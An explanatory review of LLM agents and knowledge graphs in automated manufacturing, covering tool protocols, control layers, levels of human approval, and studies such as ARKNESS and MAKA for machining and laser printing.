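# Large language model agents with knowledge graphs in automated manufacturing: what they may do alone and what people check

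## How the agents, the knowledge graphs and the machine controls fit together

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop, where it calls software tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Engineers are now connecting LLM agents to planning software, simulations and machine interfaces in factories, so that a written request can produce a machining plan, a printed part or a new temperature in a mixing tank. Many of these systems also contain a knowledge graph, which is a database of typed things (materials, machines, faults) joined by typed relations. The agent looks up facts in the graph, and ordinary industrial controllers still drive the motors, heaters and lasers. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial applications remain at an early stage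 and often follow workflows that engineers fixed in advance.

Much of the published work concerns additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which Halsey, Sprayberry and Paquit (2025), in *LLMs for Mfg*, describe as building intricate shapes layer by layer from computer-aided design (CAD) models. Three printing processes matter most for what follows. In material extrusion, a heated nozzle melts a plastic filament and lays it down in lines, one layer on the next. Parts can warp, crack or come off the platform, and stray threads of plastic or a shifted layer can spoil them. Laser sintering spreads thin layers of powder, usually plastic, and fuses the grains with a laser wherever the part should be solid. The loose powder supports the part during the build. Laser powder bed fusion, as engineers use the term for metals, melts the powder completely. Too little energy leaves unmelted gaps (lack of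 fusion), and too much creates deep vapour cavities that can leave pores (keyholing). Each alloy therefore has a process window, the range of machine settings that gives sound parts.

### The loop and the tool call

The common form of the agent loop is called ReAct, for "reason and act". *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (Pak and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes its steps. At step *t* the model has a context *c*ₜ, which contains the task and every earlier action and result. The model first writes a "thought", a passage of reasoning that the software adds to the context without acting on it. It then chooses an action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which depends on the whole context. The software carries out the action and adds the result, called the "observation", to the context before the next step begins. The loop stops when the model chooses a finishing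 action or reaches the step limit.

An agent's thoughts change nothing outside the text. It can affect a machine only through its actions, so any limit on what it may do has to apply to those actions.

An agent normally acts through a tool call, a structured request from the model, such as a database query or a machine command, that surrounding software carries out. Early systems each had their own format for these requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), is an open standard for how agents discover and call tools. Under the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally specifies the tool's parameters and their types. The model picks a tool and fills in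 the parameters, the software sends the call, and the server returns a result or an error.

Errors come in two kinds. A request that is malformed or names a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which models can seldom fix. A value out of range produces an execution error, and the standard recommends passing the error text back to the model so it can try a different value. When a nozzle temperature is rejected on a printer, for example, the model usually proposes another a moment later.

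The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call (the word used is "SHOULD"), and it mandates no particular way for users to interact with it. A factory that adopts MCP therefore has no approval step until somebody builds one. The protocol also doesn't separate tools that calculate from tools that control equipment. *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Discovery* (Pak, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2025) gave an agent MCP tools that compute an alloy's properties and map the settings at which lack of fusion is likely. A tool that starts a laser could be in the same list, with the same kind of schema. Tool descriptions may include notes about a tool's behaviour, but the protocol instructs clients to distrust those notes unless they trust the server.

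### Why settings should not come from the model's memory

An LLM trained on thousands of articles about 3D printing can often produce a plausible laser power or cutting speed without looking it up, but the value may be wrong. *PAIRS* (2025), a study of when models need to retrieve information, notes that LLMs are generally less reliable when they produce precise facts such as numbers, dates or counts from memory.

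Pak and Barati Farimani's tests show roughly how much harder it is for models to produce a fact than to recognise it. In early 2026, they put 127 questions about additive manufacturing to small open models. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, got about 88% right when choosing among four answers, and about 93% after further training on journal articles. In the short-answer version, the same model and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 each scored only around 15 out of 127, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored more than 75. Another language model marked the answers, so the exact scores may be somewhat inaccurate. The jump from 15 to 75 suggests that size closes much of the gap, and the strongest models of December 2026 are far larger than any of these.

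A larger model still lacks facts that were never in its training text, such as which powder batch is in the hopper this morning or when a technician last calibrated the laser. Pak and Barati Farimani make a similar distinction, saying that extra training suits stable knowledge, such as textbooks and articles, while looking things up suits machine logs and databases that keep changing.

Once a model has the right number, it must still use it correctly. According to *LLM-ADAM* (2026), screening a printer program before a run requires reading a long program, finding the process variables in it, knowing the valid range of each, comparing numbers, and deciding whether a deviation matters. The paper argues that a single general-purpose model is not enough for this and splits the work into stages.

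*MillBill* (2026) tests the same idea in machining, where a cutter removes material from a solid block. A program with one wrong coordinate still runs but produces the wrong part, so *MillBill* keeps all coordinates away from the model. The model proposes operations, tools and cutting parameters, drawing partly on a search of guidelines, a materials database and a knowledge graph of processes. Ordinary software then checks that each tool exists in the library, clamps speeds and feeds to the machine's limits, computes the tool's path and simulates the cut. In simulated cuts of 100 parts, published in November 2026, the system using Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, left 97.4% of the target surface within 0.1 mm of the design. The best agent that wrote its own geometry code, built on the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, reached 94.3%.

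Without a language model, the conventional software in *MillBill* reached 97.0% accuracy. Most of the accuracy therefore came from geometry algorithms, and the model added 0.4 percentage points. The model may have added more in practice, because the score measures only the shape of the finished surface and would not reflect a better choice of cutting speed. The tests involved no metal cutting, so they can't show whether it did.

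### A question, a query and three rows

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Decision Support*, built a knowledge graph for metal 3D printing. It contains 53 metals and alloys in seven families, nine processes, four kinds of feedstock (powder, wire, foil and bar stock) and the treatments a part needs after printing, such as stress relief, powder removal and heat treatment. Each of these is a node, and labelled links join the nodes. For example, a PRINTABLE_BY link connects a material to a process that can print it. The process nodes also include figures such as deposition rate, smallest feature size and largest build volume.

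The schema of a knowledge graph, called its ontology, defines which types and relations may exist and what they mean. In this graph, the ontology includes the rule that PRINTABLE_BY links a material to a process. Software with access to the ontology can detect that a PRINTABLE_BY link between a wire and a heat treatment makes no sense, even without any other information about metallurgy.

One test question was which processes print nickel-based alloys and require both powder removal and heat treatment. A preprocessing program first replaced synonyms with the graph's own terms. The software then put the question into a prompt with a summary of the ontology and more than 50 sample questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was several generations old by December 2026, used this prompt to write a query in Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j database that holds the graph.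 The query below illustrates such a translation, but only its PRINTABLE_BY label comes from Khan and colleagues.

```
MATCH (m:Material {family: "Nickel-based"})-[:PRINTABLE_BY]->(p:Process)
MATCH (p)-[:REQUIRES]->(:Treatment {name: "Powder removal"})
MATCH (p)-[:REQUIRES]->(:Treatment {name: "Heat treatment"})
RETURN DISTINCT p.name
```

The first line finds every process linked to a nickel-based alloy. The next two discard any process that lacks a link to either treatment, and the last returns the name of each remaining process once. Neo4j ran the real query, and the system reported three processes: laser powder bed fusion, its electron-beam equivalent, and laser powder directed energy deposition, in which a nozzle blows powder into a spot that a laser keeps molten.

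The model only translated the question into a query, and the three names came from the database. That translation can be wrong. The illustrative query returns any process that can print *at least one* nickel alloy. An engineer who wanted a process for *every* nickel alloy in the storeroom might have typed the same English sentence but would need a different query. The database would run either query as written. Khan and colleagues also found that the model occasionally overlooked part of a question or returned an incomplete answer when the question involved several layers of reasoning or strayed from the wording of the examples. If the model drops the heat-treatment condition, the list gets longer but looks just as well-founded. Anyone checking such an answer needs to see the query as well as the rows.

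How often this happens is unknown, because the evaluation was qualitative and covered only a handful of worked cases, with no error rate. The system is not connected to any machine, and Khan and colleagues describe no software check on the query. A person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The system is also not quite an agent in the sense used above, since it translates once and stops.

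Retrieval means selecting the relevant part of a knowledge store and placing it in the model's prompt. Software can do this by querying a graph, but more often it searches plain documents. It converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. This finds text that resembles the question, which helps with "why do parts warp?" but is less useful for a request with two conditions that must both hold. A graph query returns only rows that satisfy the conditions as written. Khan and colleagues' graph is small enough that its whole schema fits in the prompt. In a large plant the software has to select more narrowly, and Ren and colleagues suggest restricting retrieval to the equipment, process and operating conditions of the current task.

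### What a graph can and cannot guarantee

Each returned row corresponds to an entry in the database, so an engineer can trace an answer back to that entry and, if the builders recorded it, to the source document. Entries also have types, so a build volume is labelled as a build volume. Because the value comes from the database, it can't be one the model reproduced from its training data about another printer, though the model can still misstate it when writing the final sentence.

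An empty query result can mean either that no process meets the conditions or that nobody has entered the one that does. Khan and colleagues asked their system about tensile strength in different build directions, which the graph does not cover, and it correctly declined to answer. However, the refusal came from the language model, because its prompt included examples of questions to turn down, and the model might still try to answer a less familiar question.

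Graphs also go out of date. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 aerospace article as the basis for their materials and processes, so an alloy that became printable later is missing until somebody adds it. Graphs can also contain wrong entries, which are as traceable as correct ones. The risk of wrong entries probably grows when software builds the graph from technical documents and vendor datasheets, as *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026) describes for machining, because anything the software misreads is stored as a typed fact like any other.

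### The layers of factory control

Factories had automatic control long before language models, and they arrange it in layers. The lowest layer is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, acts on the difference. The target, called the setpoint, is the value the controller must maintain, such as a temperature. In most factories the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs a machine's fixed control program.

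| Layer | What it does | Time it has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Chooses processes, schedules orders and machines | Minutes to days |
| Supervisory control | Watches a line or plant and sends setpoints to the controllers | Seconds to minutes |
| PLCs and other local controllers | Hold the setpoints and step through the fixed program | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Interlocks and safety systems | Block or stop unsafe actions | Less than the hazard takes to develop, often milliseconds on a machine |

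The timing boundaries between control levels are loose. NIST gives a single range of milliseconds to minutes for supervisory and lower-level loops, and its example supervisory system polls field devices every 5 or 60 seconds.

An interlock is a fixed rule in the control system that blocks or stops an unsafe action regardless of other commands. For example, it keeps a spindle from turning while the guard is open. Plants with serious hazards add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST explains that such a system is often independent of ordinary control, so that a control failure does not impair it. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, and in those designs the access rights of any agent connected to the control side need closer review.

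Language models are slow compared with the lower layers. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a telecommunications survey, gives a typical reply time of 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models of 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end processor. An agent may need several replies for one decision, plus time for its tools to run. In metal printing, a laser spot ordinarily moves at about one metre per second, so in 200 milliseconds it travels 20 centimetres, well past the point the model was going to correct.

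*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) states the constraint formally. If the model takes τ to answer, its decisions come at least τ apart, and a decision that takes effect at time *t* rests on data from *t* − τ. An agent that needs ten seconds can act at most six times a minute, each time on readings ten seconds old. This hardly matters in a tank that warms by a degree a minute. The same survey treats a hallucination as an error δ added to the ideal setting, and bounds the resulting change in the controller's behaviour by a constant times the size of δ. This limits the change only as tightly as δ itself is limited, which is a reason to have other software clamp the model's numbers before a controller receives them.

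Most designers put the LLM above the fast control loops. According to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a language model directly inside a fast feedback loop gives no guarantee of stability or of staying within constraints, and it is far more practical to separate the model's slow decisions from fast regulation. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) considers cloud-hosted models well suited to batch processes and slow supervision, where each decision can take tens of seconds. In the design from *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents plan production and handle exceptions, while PLCs still do the repetitive, deterministic work.

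Government advice is more conservative than these designs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others, nine agencies from seven countries in all, sorts industrial computing into levels from 0 (sensors and actuators) to 5 (business networks). It places LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent that sends setpoints operates two or three levels lower. The guidance says that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure such as power and water.

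### Where a person can check, and what the agent may do alone

A person can intervene at four points and can check something different at each. Before anyone accepts a plan, an engineer can read the proposed process and settings together with the facts behind them. A mistake found at this point has wasted only time. Before a run starts, a person can examine the actual machine program, and often a simulation of it or a trial on a digital twin, which is a simulation kept in step with the real machine. This is the last chance to fix mistakes cheaply, and it catches errors that may not be visible in the plan, such as a wrong coordinate in an otherwise sensible operation.

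During the run, a person can watch and press stop, but this protects less when the process is fast. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator has a fair chance of stopping a slow mixing tank in time, but almost no chance with a laser. Inspection comes last and tests the finished part, whatever the agent's reasoning was. By then the material and machine time have already been used, and finding a pore deep inside a metal part may require an X-ray scan. Machinery law and quality standards set their own requirements for some of these checks.

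Agents also differ in what they may do without human intervention, and there are four degrees of permission. An agent that *advises* gives an answer, and a person carries it out by hand, as with Khan and colleagues' system. An agent that *proposes for approval* prepares the command itself, and software sends it once a person agrees. In the mechanism Ren and colleagues describe, the system holds the action until it has a record of the approval, and keeps the proposal and the evidence for later inspection. An agent that *acts within fixed bounds* sends commands without asking, but a validator refuses anything beyond limits that people have set. The validator is software outside the language model that accepts or rejects a proposed action before it is carried out. An agent that *acts freely* has execution authority, the power to make equipment act without any further check. The machine's own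 interlocks would still trip, but they respond only to a short list of dangers and would not block a setting that ruins the part.

The large step is from approval to bounds. When nobody is in the control room, an agent with either of the first two permissions cannot change anything on the machine, while an agent with either of the last two can keep making changes. But approval is weaker when people rely too much on the agent. CISA lists overreliance among the risks of AI in plants, because operators may miss safety information that the AI missed and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Someone who has approved many good proposals in a shift may read later ones less closely, whereas a well-chosen numerical limit applies equally to every action.

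An agent's permissions are also separate from its abilities. Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents on five levels by what they can accomplish, from tools that assist with single tasks, through agents that handle a whole scenario or coordinate several processes, to agents that improve themselves. A crude agent may control a heater directly while a very capable one is allowed only to advise. One system can also have different permissions for different actions. For example, it may query a database freely, adjust a temperature only within set limits, and need a person's approval to start the machine.

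## Planning machining: ARKNESS and the correction of aero-engine blades

A research group at the University of Connecticut has built two systems that help engineers plan computer numerical control (CNC) machining, in which a machine tool cuts metal by following a program. The first, ARKNESS, answers questions about tools and cutting speeds from a knowledge graph. The second proposes small corrections to the way a milling machine cuts titanium blades. An engineer decides whether to use what either system produces, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the engineer can recognize a wrong value.

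### How ARKNESS builds its graph

Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, set out to remove the slowest step in making a machining graph, in which paid experts read documents and enter the facts by hand. In ARKNESS, a language model does this work. The group chose eight research papers and reviews, and the beginner's handbook *Fundamentals of CNC Machining* (2016). A program converted each document to plain text and split it into paragraphs. The group then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one paragraph at a time and instructed it to list the paragraph's facts as triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them.

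GPT-4o also attached a short description to each triple, copied from the paragraph where possible. For example, it produced the triple "5-axis CNC milling machine tool, has, five axes of motion" from a passage on five-axis milling, together with the sentence that supports it. The descriptions are meant to keep the conditions under which a fact holds, which bare triples tend to lose. A database stores each triple with its description, which later serves as the evidence for an answer.

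The finished graph has 4,329 triples, 1,902 of them from the handbook. It has no fixed ontology. GPT-4o named the relations as it went along and produced 1,251 different ones, so "is used for" and "used for producing" can both appear. Unlike Khan and colleagues' 3D printing graph, this graph therefore has no rules that software could use to detect nonsensical entries.

The graph also has only 4,329 links between its 6,659 entities, so it must consist of at least 2,330 separate pieces. A search that follows links can reach only the entities in the piece where it starts.

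### How the search works

ARKNESS applies the usual similarity search to triples instead of passages. A small embedding model produces a list of numbers *q* for the question and *e*ᵢ for triple *i*, and the software scores each triple by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *e*ᵢ) = (*q* · *e*ᵢ) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*ᵢ‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. The *K* highest-scoring triples form the starting set, *C*₀.

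A beam search then widens the set. For each triple in *C*₀, the software looks up all the triples that share an entity with it and keeps the *b* most similar to the question, where *b* is the beam width. Those form *C*₁. The software repeats this step on *C*₁ to get *C*₂, and so on to a chosen depth, skipping triples it has already visited. A wider beam is less likely to miss a relevant fact but brings in more irrelevant ones. The union of all the sets is the subgraph. The software puts the subgraph's triples and their descriptions into the prompt, between a short instruction and the question.

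Unlike a graph query, such a search can't enforce conditions. The speed for drilling a steel and the speed for milling the same steel resemble each other closely, and the language model has to pick the right one. The prompt also allows the model to leave out some of what it receives, so the number in the answer need not come from the graph.

Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues later revised the paper for the *International Journal of Production Economics* (listed under 2026 on Hoang's website). In the revised version, the software chooses *K*, the number of triples it starts with, for each question. It adds half the similarity of the description to the score of the whole triple, then keeps the triples that score more than half a standard deviation above the average of a preselected pool, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 50. It may then follow links for up to ten steps. This worked better than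 a fixed ten triples for every model tested, but the size of the starting set and the use of links were changed together, so it's unclear which of the two helped.

### One cutting speed, from table to answer

One test question was about the recommended cutting speed for drilling 4140, a common alloy steel. Cutting speed is how fast the tool's edge moves across the metal, and American shops measure it in surface feet per minute (SFM). The answer, 90 SFM, is in a table in the handbook, which the machining-software company CIMCO also publishes. The same row gives 60 SFM for countersinking, 45 for reaming and 35 for cutting threads with a tap.

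A table row contains no sentence to copy, so GPT-4o has to compose one. An illustration in the journal version includes such an entry for aluminium, and an entry for 4140 in the same form would be:

```
STEEL (4140), can be, DRILLED,
"For steel (4140), the drilling speed is 90 SFM."
```

In this form, the number is in the description, and the triple records only that people drill this steel. A similarity search can find the entry, but a database query could not compare the 90 with a machine's limit, because the database stores the number as part of a sentence.

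Without the graph, the models mostly gave ranges. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, gave 50 to 300 surface feet per minute (SFM), while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion, gave 25 to 35. With the graph, all seven models tested gave 90 SFM.

The engineer still has to convert this cutting speed into a spindle speed. The handbook's formula is 3.82 times the cutting speed, divided by the tool's diameter in inches, so a half-inch drill at 90 SFM should turn at about 690 revolutions per minute (rpm).

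Drill sizes show more clearly the benefit of looking things up. Small drills are identified by number, and their diameters have to be looked up in a table because they can't be worked out from the number alone. Size 82 is 0.0125 inches across. GPT-4o-mini answered 0.4130 inches, about 33 times the correct diameter, and Llama 3.1 confused the label with the measurement and answered 0.082. GPT-4o suggested that 84 and 89 were not standard sizes. With the graph, the models gave the correct diameters.

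### The questions and the gains

The 2025 abstract reports 155 "industry-curated" questions, but the methods section reports 259, which GPT-4o wrote from the same nine documents used to build the graph. Some questions are general, such as how three-axis and five-axis machines differ, while others require an exact machining value. The journal version has 280 questions, which GPT-4o also wrote.

The models did well on general questions even without the graph, so the machining questions are more informative. The journal version reports these scores on 72 multiple-choice machining questions.

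| Model | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | 88.9% |

The largest gain was 16.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, or 12 more correct answers out of 72. The preprint had reported a 25-point gain for the same model. All seven models were several generations old by December 2026, and a stronger model would probably start from a higher score and gain less.

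The scores also depend heavily on the test. On machining questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash without a graph scored 27% in the preprint and 81% in the journal version. That difference is more than twice the largest gain from the graph in either version, so changes in the questions or in how the group posed them probably affected the scores more than the graph did.

With the graph, the 3-billion-parameter Llama was less accurate on machining questions than GPT-4o alone, although the preprint's abstract states that it matches GPT-4o. It scored about 58% against 67% in the preprint, and 77.5% against 83.3% in the journal version. Qwen 2.5 with the graph did slightly better than GPT-4o alone in the journal version, which supports the weaker claim that the graph can make some small models as accurate as GPT-4o. This matters to a factory that wants to keep its part files in-house, because the small models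 run on a single consumer graphics card and start answering in under 2.5 seconds.

The ARKNESS preprint does not establish how much of the gain comes from the graph itself. Every question came from the documents in the graph, so the test measures whether the system can find a fact that is certainly in its library. Hoang and colleagues did not compare ARKNESS with an ordinary search over the same paragraphs, which might have found the same sentences. The main multiple-choice results are also not evidence that following links helps, because they used ten triples and a search depth of zero, at which the software follows no links. For machining questions, however, the preprint reports further improvement up to a depth of about two, so following links may help.

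For open questions the paper uses ROUGE, a set of scores that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ARKNESS raised one of these scores by a factor of up to 8.1 in the preprint and 8.9 in the journal version. These scores are a poor measure of whether a number is right. An answer that copied the reference but gave 900 SFM instead of 90 would score almost perfectly because only one word would differ, while a careful answer in different words would score badly.

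Neither version of the study involved cutting a part, but the journal version estimates the financial value of its largest gain. It assumes that each wrong recommendation costs $450, so 166 fewer in every 1,000 planning decisions would save $74,700. The calculation also treats real planning decisions as if they were multiple-choice questions with known answers.

### What an evidence link proves

ARKNESS can show the engineer the triple and description behind an answer, which, according to the paper, makes its answers verifiable. This link shows which stored entry supplied a value, but not whether GPT-4o extracted the value correctly or whether it suits the machine and tool in use.

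Hoang and colleagues measured the extraction errors for the journal version. They compared 400 randomly chosen triples with their source text and found that the text supported 338 of them, or 84.5%. They also annotated 100 passages by hand and found that GPT-4o had recovered 115 of the 161 facts in them, or 71.4%.

To check for this, the journal version adds a second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, that compares each triple with a sentence from its stored context. It accepted 3,158 triples, which were added to the graph without manual review. The group reviewed the other 1,171 by hand and corrected them where necessary. The paper doesn't make clear whether the sample of 400 was taken before or after this review, so the error rate of the final graph is uncertain.

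The check can miss errors in values taken from tables. The illustration in the journal version contains an entry that links polycarbonate, a plastic, to carbide tools, with a description recommending a feed rate of 500 inches per revolution. Feed is how far the tool advances in one turn, so this would be more than 12 metres. In the handbook's table, 500 is the cutting speed for milling polycarbonate with carbide, and the feeds for the same plastic run from 0.001 to 0.009 inches. The entry may exist only in the illustration, but a checker comparing the triple (polycarbonate, machined with, carbide tools) with that description would find that they agree, because the mistake is in the description. An engineer who opened the evidence link would see the same wrong sentence and would have to check the handbook to find the error.

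The question writer made similar mistakes. A sample question in the preprint is about the feed for drilling 303 stainless steel, but all four answer choices appear in the table's row for milling that steel. The table lists drilling feeds by drill diameter, which the question doesn't specify.

Even a correctly extracted value may be wrong for the job. For 4140 steel, Open Oregon's *Speeds, Feeds, and Tapping*, a free textbook, gives 70 SFM where the handbook gives 90. The University of Florida's *Drilling and Milling Speeds and Feeds* lists 30 SFM for alloy steels in a hardened range cut with high-speed-steel tools, and its speeds are multiplied by 2.5 for carbide tools. A half-inch drill would turn at about 690 rpm at the handbook's 90 SFM and about 230 rpm at Florida's 30 SFM. The handbook describes its data as basic values for prototypes and tells readers to use the tool manufacturer's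 data when they have it.

GPT-4o's answer without the graph was 70 to 100 SFM, for annealed (softened) steel and high-speed-steel drills. The journal version treats such ranges as a weakness and the single value of 90 as an improvement. The answer of 90 has a source, but it omits the conditions in GPT-4o's answer, which are useful to a machinist because a harder steel or a different drill needs another speed.

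Another sample question, from the journal version, is about the diameter of drill size 91, which is 0.0083 inches, and the drilling speed for aluminium, which is 300 SFM. Both facts are correct, but together they make an impossible instruction, because under the handbook's formula the drill would have to turn at about 138,000 rpm. In the handbook's example, a calculation for a one-eighth-inch tool gives 9,168 rpm, and the handbook's author reduces it to 7,500, presumably because the machine turns no faster. ARKNESS has no validator that checks speeds against the spindle's limit, so the engineer has to make that correction.

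### Correcting a titanium blade

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* describes the group's second system, MAKA, from May 2026, which addresses a problem whose solution can't be looked up in a handbook. When a shop mills a thin, curved blade, the finished surface differs slightly from the design because the blade bends away from the cutter, the cutter wears, and the machine may not follow its programmed path exactly. Engineers normally adjust the program by trial and error. MAKA estimates how much each cause contributes to the error and proposes a correction.

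Its data come from 16 titanium alloy blades, each three inches long, that the Connecticut Center for Advanced Technology machined from rods on a four-axis milling machine. A scanner then measured every blade at 30 points, arranged in 15 pairs on opposite sides. Two simulations supply further data, one predicting how far the machine strays from its path and the other predicting how much the blade bends under the cutter.

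MAKA divides the work among four agents. A central agent interprets the engineer's request and passes it on, an analysis agent runs calculations, and a third agent searches a knowledge graph about machining titanium. A critic agent examines the result before the engineer receives it.

The analysis agent may not produce any non-trivial number itself. It chooses from a library of ordinary programs and supplies their inputs, and the programs do the arithmetic. For location *k* on blade number *n*, they predict the surface deviation as

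*ŝ*ₖ(*n*) = *p*ₖ + *c*ₖ + *b*ₖ(*n* − 1)

Here *p*ₖ is the simulated path error. The programs subtract it from the measured deviation of each of the 16 blades and fit a straight line to what remains. The slope *b*ₖ is the change from one blade to the next, which MAKA uses as a stand-in for tool wear. The constant *c*ₖ covers any other deviation that stays the same from blade to blade, including bending. The scatter around the line indicates how unstable the process is at that location.

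The names of these terms are partly guesses. According to the paper, *c*ₖ can't be attributed to bending alone. The slope is also an imperfect measure of wear, since changing to a new cutter halfway through the batch would interrupt the linear trend.

Another program converts the chosen correction into two offsets, which shift the tool path as if the tool had a different length or radius. The tool is tilted by 25 degrees, so a correction Δ along its axis becomes a length offset of Δ cos 25° and a radius offset of Δ sin 25°. In a published example, the length and radius offsets at the first pair of points are 0.002497 and 0.001164 inches, which correspond to a correction of about 0.0028 inches (0.07 mm).

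The same example shows that a language model can still mislabel numbers it did not calculate. The engineer asked for corrections based on blades 4 to 16. The reply describes the results as values for "inspection pairs 4–16", although the table below it lists all 15 pairs of points. The calculation may be correct, but a reader who relied on that description would misunderstand what the results cover.

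### The critic, the bounds and the record

The critic applies four checks. The answer must address the request, every number must trace back to a program's output, and every claim from the knowledge graph must cite the triples that support it. The fourth is a safety check, which requires the correction to be physically plausible, have the right sign, and stay within maximum offsets that come from the graph and the shop's own limits. The critic can accept an answer, send it back for revision, or escalate it to a person. If the answer still fails after a set number of attempts, the critic must escalate it with a list of the failed checks and the information it needs. Large scatter at a location is a reason for a smaller correction or for human judgement.

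The paper gives no values for the maximum offsets. It also does not specify whether ordinary code or the critic's language model compares an offset with its limit. This matters because a language model can misjudge the comparison, and only ordinary code would be a validator in the sense used here.

The limits that come from the graph need particularly careful checking. A language model extracted the graph's 2,701 triples from four source papers, and the paper describes repairing their format but not testing whether they match the sources. Three of the four source papers deal mainly with turning, where the workpiece spins against a fixed tool, whereas the blade is milled. A limit could therefore be correctly linked to evidence about a process that the shop isn't using.

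For each answer, MAKA records the programs it ran, their inputs and outputs, and which output each reported number came from. For claims from the graph, it also records the identifiers of their triples and the supporting text. This record is stronger than the one in ARKNESS because an engineer can rerun a calculation and get the same result. However, the record cannot reveal mistakes in the programs or the scan data.

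The engineer receives the recommendation with this record and approves or rejects it before anything enters the planning software that generates the machine's program. The engineer can also overrule the critic, and the system logs that decision. The paper doesn't describe any connection that would let MAKA send an offset to the machine.

One published example breaks the rule about calculation. When asked which cutting parameters gave the least bending, MAKA read the displacement values from an image of simulation results instead of getting them from a program. It compared 0.00089 for a spindle speed of 917 rpm with 0.00010 for 3,667 rpm and recommended the faster setting. Both values were also the lowest displacement in their row of images, while an engineer worried about bending would want to know the highest.

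### What the blade tests measured

The group tested MAKA with six open models, the largest being Qwen3-VL-30b, with about 30 billion parameters, and compared it with a single model that had the same tools. Software checked each system's tool calls on 75 questions against expert-written scripts. Both did well on questions that needed one call. When a question needed two calls, with the second depending on the first, MAKA's pass rate was up to 87.5 percentage points higher, mostly because the single model made orchestration errors, such as calling tools in the wrong order or losing an intermediate result.

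To test the critic, the group deliberately removed some of the hints about which tools a question required, then ran each question with and without the critic. With the critic, the average score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.29 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and 61% of the damaged runs were fully repaired. Part of the improvement must come from the chance to try again, which the runs without a critic did not have. The group did not test whether the critic would stop oversized or wrongly signed offsets, so the check that matters most for the blade has no measured success rate.

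The knowledge graph helped less. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about machining titanium rose from 47% to 57%, and the questions came from the same papers as the graph. Because the assistant still gets 43% of such questions wrong, an engineer who already knows the subject needs to check its answers.

In the final test, the group applied MAKA's corrections one after another in the simulation. The predicted deviation fell from around 0.01 inches to within about 0.001 inches over most of the blade. The group did not cut another blade with the corrected program. The simulations had correctly predicted that the real blades would deviate most at the tip and leading edge, but the paper doesn't claim that they matched the measured amounts point by point. The amounts matter because, if the simulation overestimates the bending, the corrected blade could be too thick in one place and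 too thin in another.

The centre already has the equipment to settle the question by cutting more blades, some with the original program and some with the corrected one. A full run of MAKA takes 4.3 seconds, so the system could easily run between blades.

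## Advice on laser settings and weld quality: two tests of agent reliability

The MAKA tests showed that a language model with reliable tools can still call them in the wrong order or lose a result along the way. Two other studies from 2026 measure such mistakes in more detail. One tests an agent that recommends laser settings for metal printing, and the other tests six models on questions about batches of welds. Neither agent uses a knowledge graph. Neither is connected to a machine either, so both can only advise, unlike the agents that change a real printer's settings.

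In both studies, the researchers worked out the expected answers by calling the same tools the agents used, but without a language model. An agent that repeats a tool's mistake is therefore scored as correct, and nearly every lost point is due to something the agent did.

### A fast substitute for slow simulations

*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent from Carnegie Mellon University that helps engineers print 316L, a common stainless steel, by laser powder bed fusion. The agent advises on the laser's power *P* and scanning speed *V*. Its language model is Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers accessed in October 2026, when Anthropic had already released several newer models.

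The main aim is to reduce spatter. As the laser melts the powder, metal vapour throws out droplets and drags loose grains along. Both land on powder the laser has yet to melt and can cause pores or rough surfaces in later layers.

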